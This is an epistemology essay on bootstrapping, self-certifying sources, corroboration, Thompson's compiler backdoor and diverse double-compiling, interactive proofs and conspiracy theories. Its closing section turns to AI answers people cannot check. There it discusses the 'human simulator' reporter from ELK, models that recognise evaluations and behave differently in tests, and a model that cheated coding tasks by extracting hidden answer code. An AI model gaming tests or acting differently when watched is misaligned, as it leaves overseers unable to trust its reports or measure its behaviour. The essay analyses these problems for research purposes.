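Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2010 that people can bootstrap even when they already know their source is reliable. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is right nine times out of ten. Each day she has good reason to believe the reading is correct. After ten days she has recorded all ten readings as correct, which suggests that the gauge is better than she thought. But the probability that all ten were correct is only 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Weisberg thinks her mistake is the last step, when she generalises from the record. She relied on the gauge for every entry, so she can't treat the entries as new evidence about the gauge.

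Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the fault can't lie only in generalising from many cases. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then she needs only one reading. If the gauge reads "full", she can reason that the tank is full, so the gauge was right this time, so it is always right. Weisberg's objection that she is reusing the gauge's output as evidence about the gauge still seems to apply.

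Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that Weisberg's ban on such reasoning is too broad and that modest restrictions would be enough to stop Roxanne. Scientists sometimes use a theory to help test that same theory. For example, one gas law states that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. A physicist can measure a gas, use the law to calculate the constant, then heat the gas and see whether the law predicts the new pressure. This test is fair because the new pressure might not have matched the prediction, whereas Roxanne would have counted any reading as a success.

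### Passing a test that nothing could fail

Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a *no-lose investigation*. Before she starts, she can work out that it will never give her a reason to distrust the gauge. If it still gave her a reason to trust a reliable gauge, she could win but could not lose. He argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow this, except in a few odd cases, such as when a person will forget some of her evidence. Melchior reports that Weisberg named this diagnosis "no risk, no gain".

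In another of Titelbaum's examples, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if he has any, and otherwise invent equally convincing ones. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and all his tales are true. But the King still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he had arranged to hear convincing tales either way.

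Roxanne recorded that the gauge was right at every reading. Given her method, she was certain to produce that record whether the gauge was reliable or broken, so the likelihood ratio is one. If she began by giving the gauge a 0.5 probability of being reliable, she should still give it 0.5 after a thousand readings.

A source's claim to be reliable is not evidence of its reliability if an unreliable source would be just as likely to make it. If honest and dishonest people would all say "I am honest", hearing someone say it doesn't change the odds that they are honest. In real life, a few dishonest people confess, so a denial can be weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a shopkeeper asks her staff whether they have ever stolen from the till. All the innocent ones say no, and so do 98 per cent of the thieves. A denial is then about 1.02 times as probable from an innocent person as from a thief,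 so if the odds of innocence were 9 to 1 before the denial, they rise to about 9.2 to 1. A confession would be much stronger evidence of guilt, since no innocent person in this example would confess.

### What consistency can show

If a source makes several claims, we can check whether they contradict each other. If a witness says on Monday that the getaway car was red all over and on Thursday that it was blue all over, at least one of his statements is false. You can tell this without knowing anything about the car. But you have to remember what he said on Monday and reason correctly about it, so the check wouldn't help a victim of global corruption. It also gives only a minimum number of errors. If you ask him ten questions twice and he contradicts himself on three of them, at least three of his twenty answers are wrong, but you don't know which.

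Suppose he answers ten yes-or-no questions twice and gives the same answers both times. He might be telling the truth, answering at random, or lying from a memorised story. If he answers at random, the chance that all ten answers match is 1 in 1,024. The table shows how the matching answers change some made-up starting probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of ten matches | Probability after |
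|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Answers at random | 0.4 | 1/1,024 | 0.0007 |
| Liar with a fixed story | 0.1 | 1 | 0.167 |

The test has almost ruled out random answers, so you now have much better reason to think the witness is truthful, but also more reason to think he is a careful liar. The odds of truth over lying are still 5 to 1, because a truthful witness and a careful liar were equally likely to produce this result. A source can also be consistently wrong without anyone lying, as when a thermometer always reads three degrees too high.

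*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts trusting a witness solely because he says he is reliable, which is dogmatic, with critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. This seems right about ordinary witnesses, because real liars do slip, and a longer story gives them more to keep track of. If most liars would have contradicted themselves somewhere in three days of questioning, a witness who didn't is less likely to be a liar. But consistent testimony is no evidence against a deceiver who would never slip, which is the kind the sceptic describes.

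Alvin Goldman made a related point about eyesight. If your vision were unreliable in a random way, you might see a door one moment and a bookcase in the same place the next. Your beliefs would become inconsistent, and you would stop trusting your eyes. So even under Nozick's sensitivity condition, you might know that your vision is reliable, provided that any failure would have been random. If it would have failed systematically, you would have gone on trusting it, and your belief that it is reliable would not meet the condition.

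Some epistemically circular arguments are better than others. The argument from successful prediction relies on the senses throughout, but it is not a no-lose investigation, because when you reach for a cup you can see, your fingers might close on nothing. They usually close on a cup, which is evidence against random error for much the same reason that Huemer thought orderly experience was evidence against a vat that could give you any experience. But it is not evidence against a vat whose computer supplies both the sight and the feel of the cup.

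### The problem of the criterion

We could prevent bootstrapping altogether by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. The Pyrrhonian sceptics of ancient Greece saw where such a demand leads. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their *problem of the criterion* as a conflict between two requirements:

1. You can know that a belief from a source is true only if you first know that the source is reliable.
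2. You can know that a source is reliable only if you first know that some beliefs from it are true.

You might try to check the beliefs with another source, but you would first have to know that the other source was reliable, which would require a third. Your sources are limited, so you would eventually return to one you had already used. You would then need to know that it was reliable before you could know that it was reliable. This circle is logical, and so worse than the epistemic circle that the requirement was supposed to prevent. Anyone who accepts both requirements has to conclude that nobody knows anything.

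Reid himself rejected the second requirement. He thought it self-evident that our faculties are reliable, and held that we know this through a special faculty, common sense. But how do we know that common sense is reliable? If we know it through common sense, Reid seems to be taking the man's word for his own honesty after all. Wright's entitlement avoids this problem because it isn't supposed to come from any source, but it leaves us trusting our faculties without evidence that they are reliable.

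The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm rejected the first requirement. He was a *particularist*, someone who starts with particular things we seem to know and uses them to judge theories of knowledge. A *methodist* starts with a general test for knowledge and accepts only what passes it. Chisholm admitted that his starting point might seem the wrong one, but asked "where else could we start?" Mattey notes that settling the dispute would require deciding whether an ordinary claim to know something is more plausible than a principle that rules it out, and that it is hard to see how anyone could decide this neutrally.

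So either we trust some source without independent evidence that it is reliable, or we trust none. Van Cleve argued that any theory strict enough to exclude bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and most philosophers faced with that choice would rather accept a theory that makes knowledge too easy to get than one that makes it impossible.

Alston makes the same choice and tries to identify its drawbacks. He thinks you can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside, and can even show that you are. But if you try to defend every premise you used, and every premise of that defence, you will soon have to assume that perception is reliable in order to argue that it is. He concludes that nobody can complete such a defence for any belief, but he insists that beliefs can still be justified. A source cannot certify itself, however, because any support it gives to its own reliability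 depends on its already being reliable.

If we trust a source without proof, we still have to decide which source to trust. In a 1993 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that a crystal-gazer could use his argument too. If crystal balls are reliable, we can use their own record to show it. A crystal-gazer who contradicts herself fails her own test, but to detect one who is consistent but unreliable, we need another source, such as seeing whether her predictions came true.

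## What can be established when only some sources are corrupted?

You can fairly test a crystal-gazer by waiting to see whether her predictions come true, because she doesn't control what you see when the day arrives. Most deception outside philosophy likewise corrupts only some of your sources and leaves others to check them against, though you often don't know which ones are sound.

### When witnesses agree

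Suppose you want to know whether a bridge is open, and you initially think the chances are even. You ask people who are each right 80 per cent of the time, both when the bridge is open and when it is shut. If one says it is open, the odds that it is open become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

If a second witness agrees, and the two witnesses' mistakes are *independent*, you can multiply their probabilities. Mistakes are independent if, once you know the state of the bridge, learning that one witness got it wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did. Both would say "open" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the bridge is open, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is shut. The odds that it is open are then 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Each further witness who agrees multiplies the odds by four, so ten agreeing witnesses would make them more than a million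 to one.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single deceiver wrote every report, and that he would have made them all say "open" whatever the state of the bridge. If the bridge is open, the chance that n witnesses all say so is 0.9 × 0.8^n + 0.1. If it is shut, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2^n + 0.1. You started at even odds, so the probability that the bridge is open is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

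P(open | n reports) = (0.9 × 0.8^n + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8^n + 0.9 × 0.2^n + 0.2)

For two witnesses, this is 0.676 / 0.812, or about 0.83. The table gives the other results and the probability that the deceiver wrote the reports.

| Witnesses, all saying "open" | Bridge is open, if they are certainly independent | Bridge is open, with a 10% chance of a deceiver | Deceiver wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
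| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | over 0.99999 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

After the third witness, further agreement lowers the probability that the bridge is open. Ten honest people who are each wrong a fifth of the time would all say "open" only about 11 per cent of the time, even if the bridge were open, whereas the deceiver would produce that result every time. Each additional unanimous report therefore makes it more likely that he is behind them all, and his reports tell you nothing about the bridge. With enough witnesses, the probability falls back towards 0.5, where you started. It would fall further if he always had them say the opposite of the truth. Ten unanimous witnesses would then leave you at about 0.49, and more would take you towards zero.

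If eight witnesses said "open" and two disagreed, that would be much stronger evidence that the bridge is open than if all ten said "open". This deceiver never lets his witnesses disagree, so a split shows that he wasn't involved, and the odds that the bridge is open become 4^6, or 4,096, to 1. A cleverer deceiver would include a couple of dissenters, and then a split would no longer rule him out.

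When ten reports agree, the value of an eleventh that also agrees depends heavily on its source. If the same deceiver might have scripted it, it lowers the probability that the reported claim is true from 0.66 to 0.64. A report from an equally reliable witness whom the deceiver certainly couldn't have reached raises that probability to 0.89.

Reports can share an origin without anyone intending to deceive, as when ten newspapers print the same agency story. Even people who work separately may make the same mistakes. Some engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams separately write the same program and using the output that most of the programs gave. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, presumably because some parts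 of the task were hard for everyone.

### A flaw that leaves no trace

Independence is especially hard to get when the thing you are checking made the tools you would check it with. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic example. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, delivered the paper as his Turing Award lecture.

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into machine code, which a computer can run but people can read only with great effort. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use an old copy of the compiler to translate the source code of the new one.

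Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character that computers store as the number 11. She writes the number into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The resulting compiler handles the symbol correctly, so she can replace the 11 in the source code with the symbol itself. Every later copy of the compiler will still handle the symbol correctly, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source code.

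He then used the same mechanism to hide a flaw. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the password-checking program, it made that program accept an extra password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated its own source code. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source code with the corrupted compiler got another corrupted compiler.

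Reading the source code doesn't help here, because the flaw isn't in it. A common test is to have a compiler translate its own source code repeatedly and check that the results match, but Thompson's compiler would pass because it reproduces the flaw each time. This is another case of using a source to check itself. Someone could inspect the machine code, but they would need a program to display it, and that program might also be corrupt. Thompson added that he could have hidden the flaw at a lower level, even in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

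Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can follow this advice, since it would mean writing their own compiler and perhaps building their own computer. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson's own version had a bug that made the compiler grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. People noticed this and experimented until the flaw stopped copying itself. Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was.

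### A second compiler

Victims can't count on a deceiver to make mistakes. Wheeler developed a more dependable defence, *diverse double-compiling*, from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Suppose you suspect your compiler. You have its source code, and you also have a second compiler that somebody else wrote. You can't just translate the source code with the second compiler and compare the result with the program you suspect, because different compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, much as two translators of a novel choose different words. But the two translations ought to *do* the same thing. If the source code of a program tells the computer to add two and two and print the answer, both versions of the program will print 4. The method makes use of this in three steps:

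1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives you a new compiler, whose machine code looks different but which should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the compiler you suspect.

In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been compiled from this same source code by an earlier copy of itself. If it was, and nobody has tampered with it, both programs in the final comparison came from the same source code through compilers that behave the same way, so they should match bit for bit. If the suspect compiler contains a flaw like Thompson's, the new compiler will lack it and the two will differ, unless the second compiler inserted the same flaw.

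Wheeler proved formally that a match means the suspect program corresponds to its source code, provided certain assumptions hold, including that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. He also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one with a malicious flaw.

The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It can be slow, full of bugs, or even malicious, as long as none of this affects the translation you ask it to do. Similarly, a witness with a grudge against the police can still corroborate what a bus driver says about a bridge. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way, but you can choose the second one after the attack, or even write a simple one yourself and keep it secret.

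A match is stronger evidence when the compilers are more different from each other. Wheeler describes a check of GNU Mes, a small compiler designed as a safe starting point for building an operating system from source code. The testers ran the check on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the systems used for the check were so similar. A flaw that had spread through GCC years earlier might have been in all three versions. The testers later repeated the check with an unrelated compiler, which should count for more.

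A match also shows only that the program does what its source code specifies, so somebody still has to read the source code. In 2016, users discovered that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code that collected data about the programs it produced. Wheeler notes that his method wouldn't typically detect this kind of addition. The comparison itself must also be trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled the computer used to compare the two programs could make it report a match even if they differed.

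### Questioning someone you do not trust

Sometimes only one party can answer a question, so there is no second source. It may still be possible to establish that the answer is right. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined the *interactive proof*, a kind of conversation that makes this possible. One party, the prover, has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The other, the checker, can do only fairly quick calculations but can toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim almost every time, and no prover may have more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

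Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an example involving graphs in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them, like a map of towns and roads. You can shuffle a graph by renumbering its points while leaving the lines in place. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if shuffling can turn one into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by showing you a shuffle that works. Proving that no shuffle works is much harder. A graph with 20 points has about 2.4 billion billion shuffles, and nobody knows of a short written proof that would always let you avoid checking them all.

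Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. You can test her like this:

1. Toss a coin where she can't see it, and use the result to pick one of the graphs.
2. Shuffle the graph at random and send it to her.
3. Ask her which of the two it was.
4. Repeat with a new toss and a new shuffle.

If the graphs are different, she can compare what you sent with each of them and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so she can only guess. Her chance of passing is then one in two for a single round and one in 2^20, or about one in a million, for twenty rounds.

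The Impossible Whopper, a meatless burger, inspired this test in Bun's *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (2023). If a friend insists that she can tell it from the beef version, you can test her even if you can't taste the difference yourself. You toss a coin in the kitchen to choose which burger to serve her, then ask her which it is.

The test is powerful because its likelihood ratio is high. Twenty right answers are certain if the claim is true and the prover is honest, and about a million times less likely if the claim is false. Odds of a thousand to one against the claim therefore become about a thousand to one in its favour. A liar with a memorised story can pass any test of consistency, but she can't prepare for this one because the right answers depend on coins you haven't yet tossed. Goldreich and colleagues point out that without the checker's coins, interactive proofs would be no more powerful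 than ordinary short proofs. A prover could then predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand.

In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that the method works for any problem a computer could solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This holds even if solving the problem would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex.

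You don't have to trust the prover at all, but you do have to trust other parts of the test. The coin must be random, and in the test with graphs she must not see it, or she could give the right answer every time. You also need to correctly shuffle the graph you picked, remember which one it was, and hear the answer she actually gave. If somebody could alter your memory of the coin toss after each answer, the prover could pass by guessing.

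This particular test requires secret coins, but Goldwasser and colleagues report a proof that any claim someone can establish with secret coins can also be established by a different test, in which the prover sees each coin as soon as it lands. She still must not be able to predict the coins or choose how they fall. A deceiver who controls all your experience could do both. In a vat, the computer produces the coin, the toss and the result you see, so it knows which graph you picked before you ask.

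You might try to avoid this by making the random choice in your head, since the usual vat leaves the brain to do its own thinking. If you could choose truly at random, shuffle the graph and remember your choice, all without the computer reading your thoughts, the test would work even in a vat and establish that two graphs are different. But you couldn't establish that you have hands this way. The checker in an interactive proof starts with a complete description of the things the claim is about, here the two graphs, and a brain in a vat has no such description of the world outside.

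### Conspiracies that keep growing

People rarely have mathematical tests of this kind for claims about public events, and have to rely on reports from others. Schönbaumsfeld (2024), in *Partners in crime?*, describes an email from a former student who had heard that she had Covid. He was surprised to learn that the virus existed, because he believed the pandemic was a cover for a plot by Bill Gates to take over the world. She asked whether almost every news outlet and scientific journal could be part of the plot, and he replied that Gates funded and controlled them all. He said he had started taking such theories seriously after studying Descartes's demon in her class.

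Schönbaumsfeld argues that theories like his resemble sceptical hypotheses, because a believer can explain away any evidence against them as the work of the deceiver. She contrasts them with theories about *local* conspiracies, such as the Watergate scandal, which people outside the plot can investigate and expose. A *global* conspiracy would control nearly every source that might expose it. But it would still fall well short of global corruption, because the conspirators would not tamper with their victims' eyesight, memory or arithmetic.

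Enlarging a conspiracy theory to explain away a report makes the theory less probable. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a company has invented a disease, and five organisations then report that the disease is real. All five would say so if it were real. If it were invented, each would expose the fraud unless the conspirators had recruited it. Assume they had a one in five chance of recruiting each organisation and keeping it quiet. The probability of getting all five reports from a fraud is then 0.2^5, or 0.00032, and the odds against the theory go from even to 3,125 to 1.

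The believer may answer that all five organisations are in the plot, and that this larger theory predicts their reports perfectly. It does, but Huemer's point to Caplan applies here too: adding assumptions to fit the evidence lowers a theory's initial probability. The larger theory needed five recruitments to succeed, so it began with 0.00032 of the original theory's probability, and the odds against it are still 3,125 to 1.

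The student's better answer was that one man controlled everything. If that is true, nobody has to recruit the organisations one at a time, and the situation is again that of a deceiver who wrote every report. Suppose that, if there is a fraud, there is a 1 per cent chance that one person controls everyone who might report on it. The probability of the five reports, given a fraud, is then slightly more than 0.01, and the odds against the theory are only about 97 to 1. Five more reports would raise them to just 100 to 1. The believer has to accept a low starting probability for central control, but after that he can explain away any number of reports while barely lowering the probability of his theory. This may be why more of the same evidence so seldom persuades anyone who believes such a theory.

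A better check is a report that the supposed controller couldn't have arranged. A nurse you have known for years could tell you what she saw on her ward. A rival company or a hostile government would gain by exposing the fraud, so their confirmation that the disease is real is good evidence. You can also investigate how likely central control is by checking records of who owns newspapers and who funds journals. Sometimes it is likely, as in Schönbaumsfeld's example of Russia, where the state controls the news programmes. A viewer there who picks up a different account of the war in Ukraine from the BBC would be dogmatic to ignore it, however many domestic channels agree with one another.

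Schönbaumsfeld also makes the stronger claim that a theory which can accommodate any evidence rules nothing out and so has no content. This seems too strong. The student's theory ruled out the virus existing, and it was false because the virus exists. A theory can also be compatible with all possible evidence and still make some of it much less probable than the rest, as Huemer argued about the bare vat hypothesis.

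Schönbaumsfeld's objection that global conspiracy theories undermine themselves is more persuasive. People often defend these theories by pointing out that real conspiracies, such as Watergate, have happened, but they know about Watergate from newspapers and official records. If these sources are reliable, no plot controls them all, and if they aren't, believers lose their evidence that conspiracies happen. Believers also can't tell whether some other group, such as the Freemasons, planted the evidence for the plot they believe in. Like the argument about Boltzmann brains, this removes a reason for believing the theory but doesn't show that it is false. Schönbaumsfeld accepts that nobody can refute a global doubt.

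A more careful believer could accept the philosopher Lee Basham's view that public institutions often deceive people when powerful interests are at stake, and still trust the newspapers about a president who has already resigned. That view gives him a reason to suspect particular stories, but Schönbaumsfeld is right that it doesn't support Basham's further claim that a global conspiracy has a serious probability. Similarly, a boy who sometimes pretends to be ill to avoid school may not be pretending every time.

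Schönbaumsfeld concludes that we needn't take either global conspiracies or brains in vats seriously. But the calculation for the conspiracy is hard to apply to the vat. Conspiracy theories tend to need further claims as contrary reports come in, and people can roughly judge how improbable each addition is from what they know about secrecy, money and newspapers. The vat hypothesis needs no additions, because the computer was supplying every experience from the start. And everything anyone knows about how hard such a vat would be to build came through the senses that the vat would control.

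## Does the sceptical argument apply to AI answers that nobody can check?

Suppose archaeologists dig up clay tablets in a script that nobody can read. They give photographs of the tablets to an AI system, which produces translations. According to its translation, one tablet is a receipt for twelve goats. No other record of the sale survives, so the archaeologists' only way to find out whether it happened is to ask the system again.

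An AI answer is *uncheckable* if the person using it cannot establish whether it is true without relying on the system that gave it. The same answer can therefore be uncheckable for one person but not another. A patient who knows no radiology can't check what an AI system tells her about her scan, but a radiologist can.

### Goats and vats

The archaeologists are in some ways like a brain in a vat. All their evidence about the sale comes through the system. If the system had invented the receipt, the translation could read exactly as it does now. They can't bypass the system to check the sale itself, just as the brain can't bypass its computer.

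But any corruption here would be local. The archaeologists can still see the tablet, count the signs on it and remember yesterday's translation. They can find out who built the system, and they can try it on scripts they know. None of this lets them observe the goats, but it bears on whether they should believe the translation.

The archaeologists can also ignore the system and leave the tablet untranslated. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) sets radical scepticism aside because nobody can in practice distrust everything at once. People can, however, distrust a single AI system.

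Another difference is that nobody has ever found a BIV, so there is no record of how often people turn out to be one. People have caught AI systems giving false accounts of their own actions, and they can count the cases they catch.

These differences matter more for some of the sceptic's arguments than for others. The argument from certainty is no stronger, since it still assumes that knowledge requires a guarantee. The closure argument starts from the point that if the archaeologists know the tablet records a sale of goats, they can work out that the system didn't invent the sale. The sceptic says they don't know that it didn't, so they don't know about the sale either. Sosa could reply to the vat version of this argument that your belief is safe, because you could not easily have been a brain in a vat. But the safety of the archaeologists' belief depends on how often systems like this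 invent translations of tablets like these. If they often do, the archaeologists are like the driver among the fake barns, and the sceptic's premise is true by ordinary standards. The archaeologists may know about the sale if such inventions are very rare, even if they can't show that they know.

The parity premise applies only partly to AI answers. The translation alone doesn't favour "the system read the tablet correctly" over "the system produced a plausible receipt", because both hypotheses predict a text like this one. But the archaeologists have other evidence, which may favour one hypothesis over the other. So the sceptic can conclude that the answer is no evidence of its own accuracy, but she can't rule out other support for it.

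Several replies to the sceptic are less useful here than against the vat. Putnam's and Chalmers's replies don't help, because the archaeologists' word "goat" refers to goats, and no pattern in a computer makes it true that somebody sold twelve goats. The system's reliability isn't one of Wright's cornerstones, since people can study the ancient world without relying on it. Reading the system's answer is more like reading Pryor's fuel gauge than like seeing a light ahead, so any justification the answer gives depends on what you know about the system.

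### A thousand correct translations

The obvious thing to find out about the instrument is its track record. Suppose the archaeologists try the system on 1,000 tablets in scripts they can read, and it gets every one right. A system that made random errors on 1 per cent of tablets would have managed this with a probability of

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 times in 100,000. So the archaeologists can be nearly sure that the system isn't careless in this way.

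But the archaeologists also want to know whether the AI is accurate on every tablet or only on tablets that somebody can check. Both hypotheses predict 1,000 correct translations, so the test can't distinguish between them, just as consistent answers couldn't distinguish a truthful witness from a liar with a fixed story. Ruling out carelessness makes both hypotheses a little more probable, but if the odds were 19 to 1 in favour of accuracy on every tablet before the test, they are still 19 to 1 afterwards. Testing another thousand tablets wouldn't change those odds, which came entirely from what the archaeologists thought at the start.

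A system can be selective without intending to deceive. It might translate Latin well because its developers trained it on a lot of Latin, and then produce plausible nonsense for a script with no known translations. Paaßen and colleagues think it appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it beyond them. Any inference from a sample requires that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Here, somebody knows what every tested tablet means, and that difference from the untested tablets could matter a great deal.

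The archaeologists would do better if they could hide the test. Imagine that one of them has secretly deciphered a script that everyone else thinks is unreadable. Suppose a selective system invents one translation in five whenever it does not detect a test, and let d be the fraction of tests it detects. The chance that it gets n hidden tests right is then

(1 − 0.2 × (1 − d))^n

If the system detects nine tests in ten, it has about a 0.13 chance of getting 100 of them right, so a perfect score would raise the odds from 19 to 1 to about 143 to 1. If it detects 99 in 100, a perfect score would raise them only to about 23 to 1. If it detects every test, the odds stay at 19 to 1. The archaeologists therefore learn less from testing when the system is better at telling a test from real use.

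Even a perfectly hidden test has to use a tablet that somebody can read. A system whose accuracy depended on whether any human could know the answer might therefore pass such tests without being able to detect them. An ordinary training method could produce such a system.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how with a story about a diamond in a vault. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI system runs the vault, which is full of sensors and machinery. It uses a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

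Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the video. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or interferes with the camera, can produce the same video as one that stops the robber. Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help, but a capable enough system might find a sequence that produces misleading footage on all of them.

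The predictor must in some way account for tampering to predict what a tampered-with camera will show, so the information people want is already inside the system. The natural idea is to add a *reporter*, a second part that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the right answer, and hope it keeps answering correctly in cases they can't follow.

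Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports which human description fits. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer, regardless of where the diamond is.

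| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the robber on camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes it on camera | No | No | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases all resemble the first two rows, because those are the cases where people are sure what happened. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers differ from the ones people supplied. The two reporters give identical answers in these cases, so they have the same loss, and the data provides no basis for choosing between them. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

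People could label some cases from the third row by asking one person to plan a theft that would deceive other viewers, then using the thief's account of what happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough viewer who checks for every trick a human being could think of. That reporter would get all the thief's cases right and still go wrong if the AI system used a trick based on physics that no human being understands. People couldn't label cases that depend on such physics. They might learn more physics with the help of other AI systems, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that they could learn everything the predictor had learned, at least not without far more computing power.

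The same difficulty arises without cameras. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model trained with rewards for answers that people consider true. The model gets the same reward whether it has learned to tell the truth or to say whatever the questioner thinks is true. If the questioner asks whether it is now completely honest, it answers "yes" in both cases, like the man in Reid's example.

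The thought experiment shows that human judgements alone can't separate the two reporters, but not that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would find the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. Their method rejects any training strategy that fails in even one conceivable case, however unlikely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement that followed the report, called the problem unsolved in the worst case and added that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". In the terms of the tablets example, the argument establishes that the likelihood ratio is one but leaves the starting odds open.

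### Have AI systems behaved selectively?

Evidence about real systems could shift those starting odds. The most direct evidence comes from comparing how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves elsewhere. Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests meant to check whether they behave as intended. The version on OpenAI's site cites examples involving OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

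Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings that appear during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, between 57.0 and 83.7 per cent of test runs included reasoning that stated the model was being evaluated. In real use, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent.

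All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. This may be because the models' reasoning often misidentified the test's purpose. Runs in which the reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when it identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which called for the opposite behaviour. The success rate over all runs was 46.1 per cent.

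Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. The runs also weren't assigned their guesses at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a test score carries over to real use, in either direction. This weakens the case for relying on a track record, though it isn't evidence that these models hide bad behaviour from their testers.

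OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae. Small inconsistencies in invented data can reveal a test, so one that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. However, another OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, reports that simulations of ordinary use, unlike traditional tests, can bring the rate at which models think they are being tested close to the rate in real use. In the calculation about hidden tests, this would mean a lower d, and so a more informative track record.

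In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered a different form of selectivity. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as set. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

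The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

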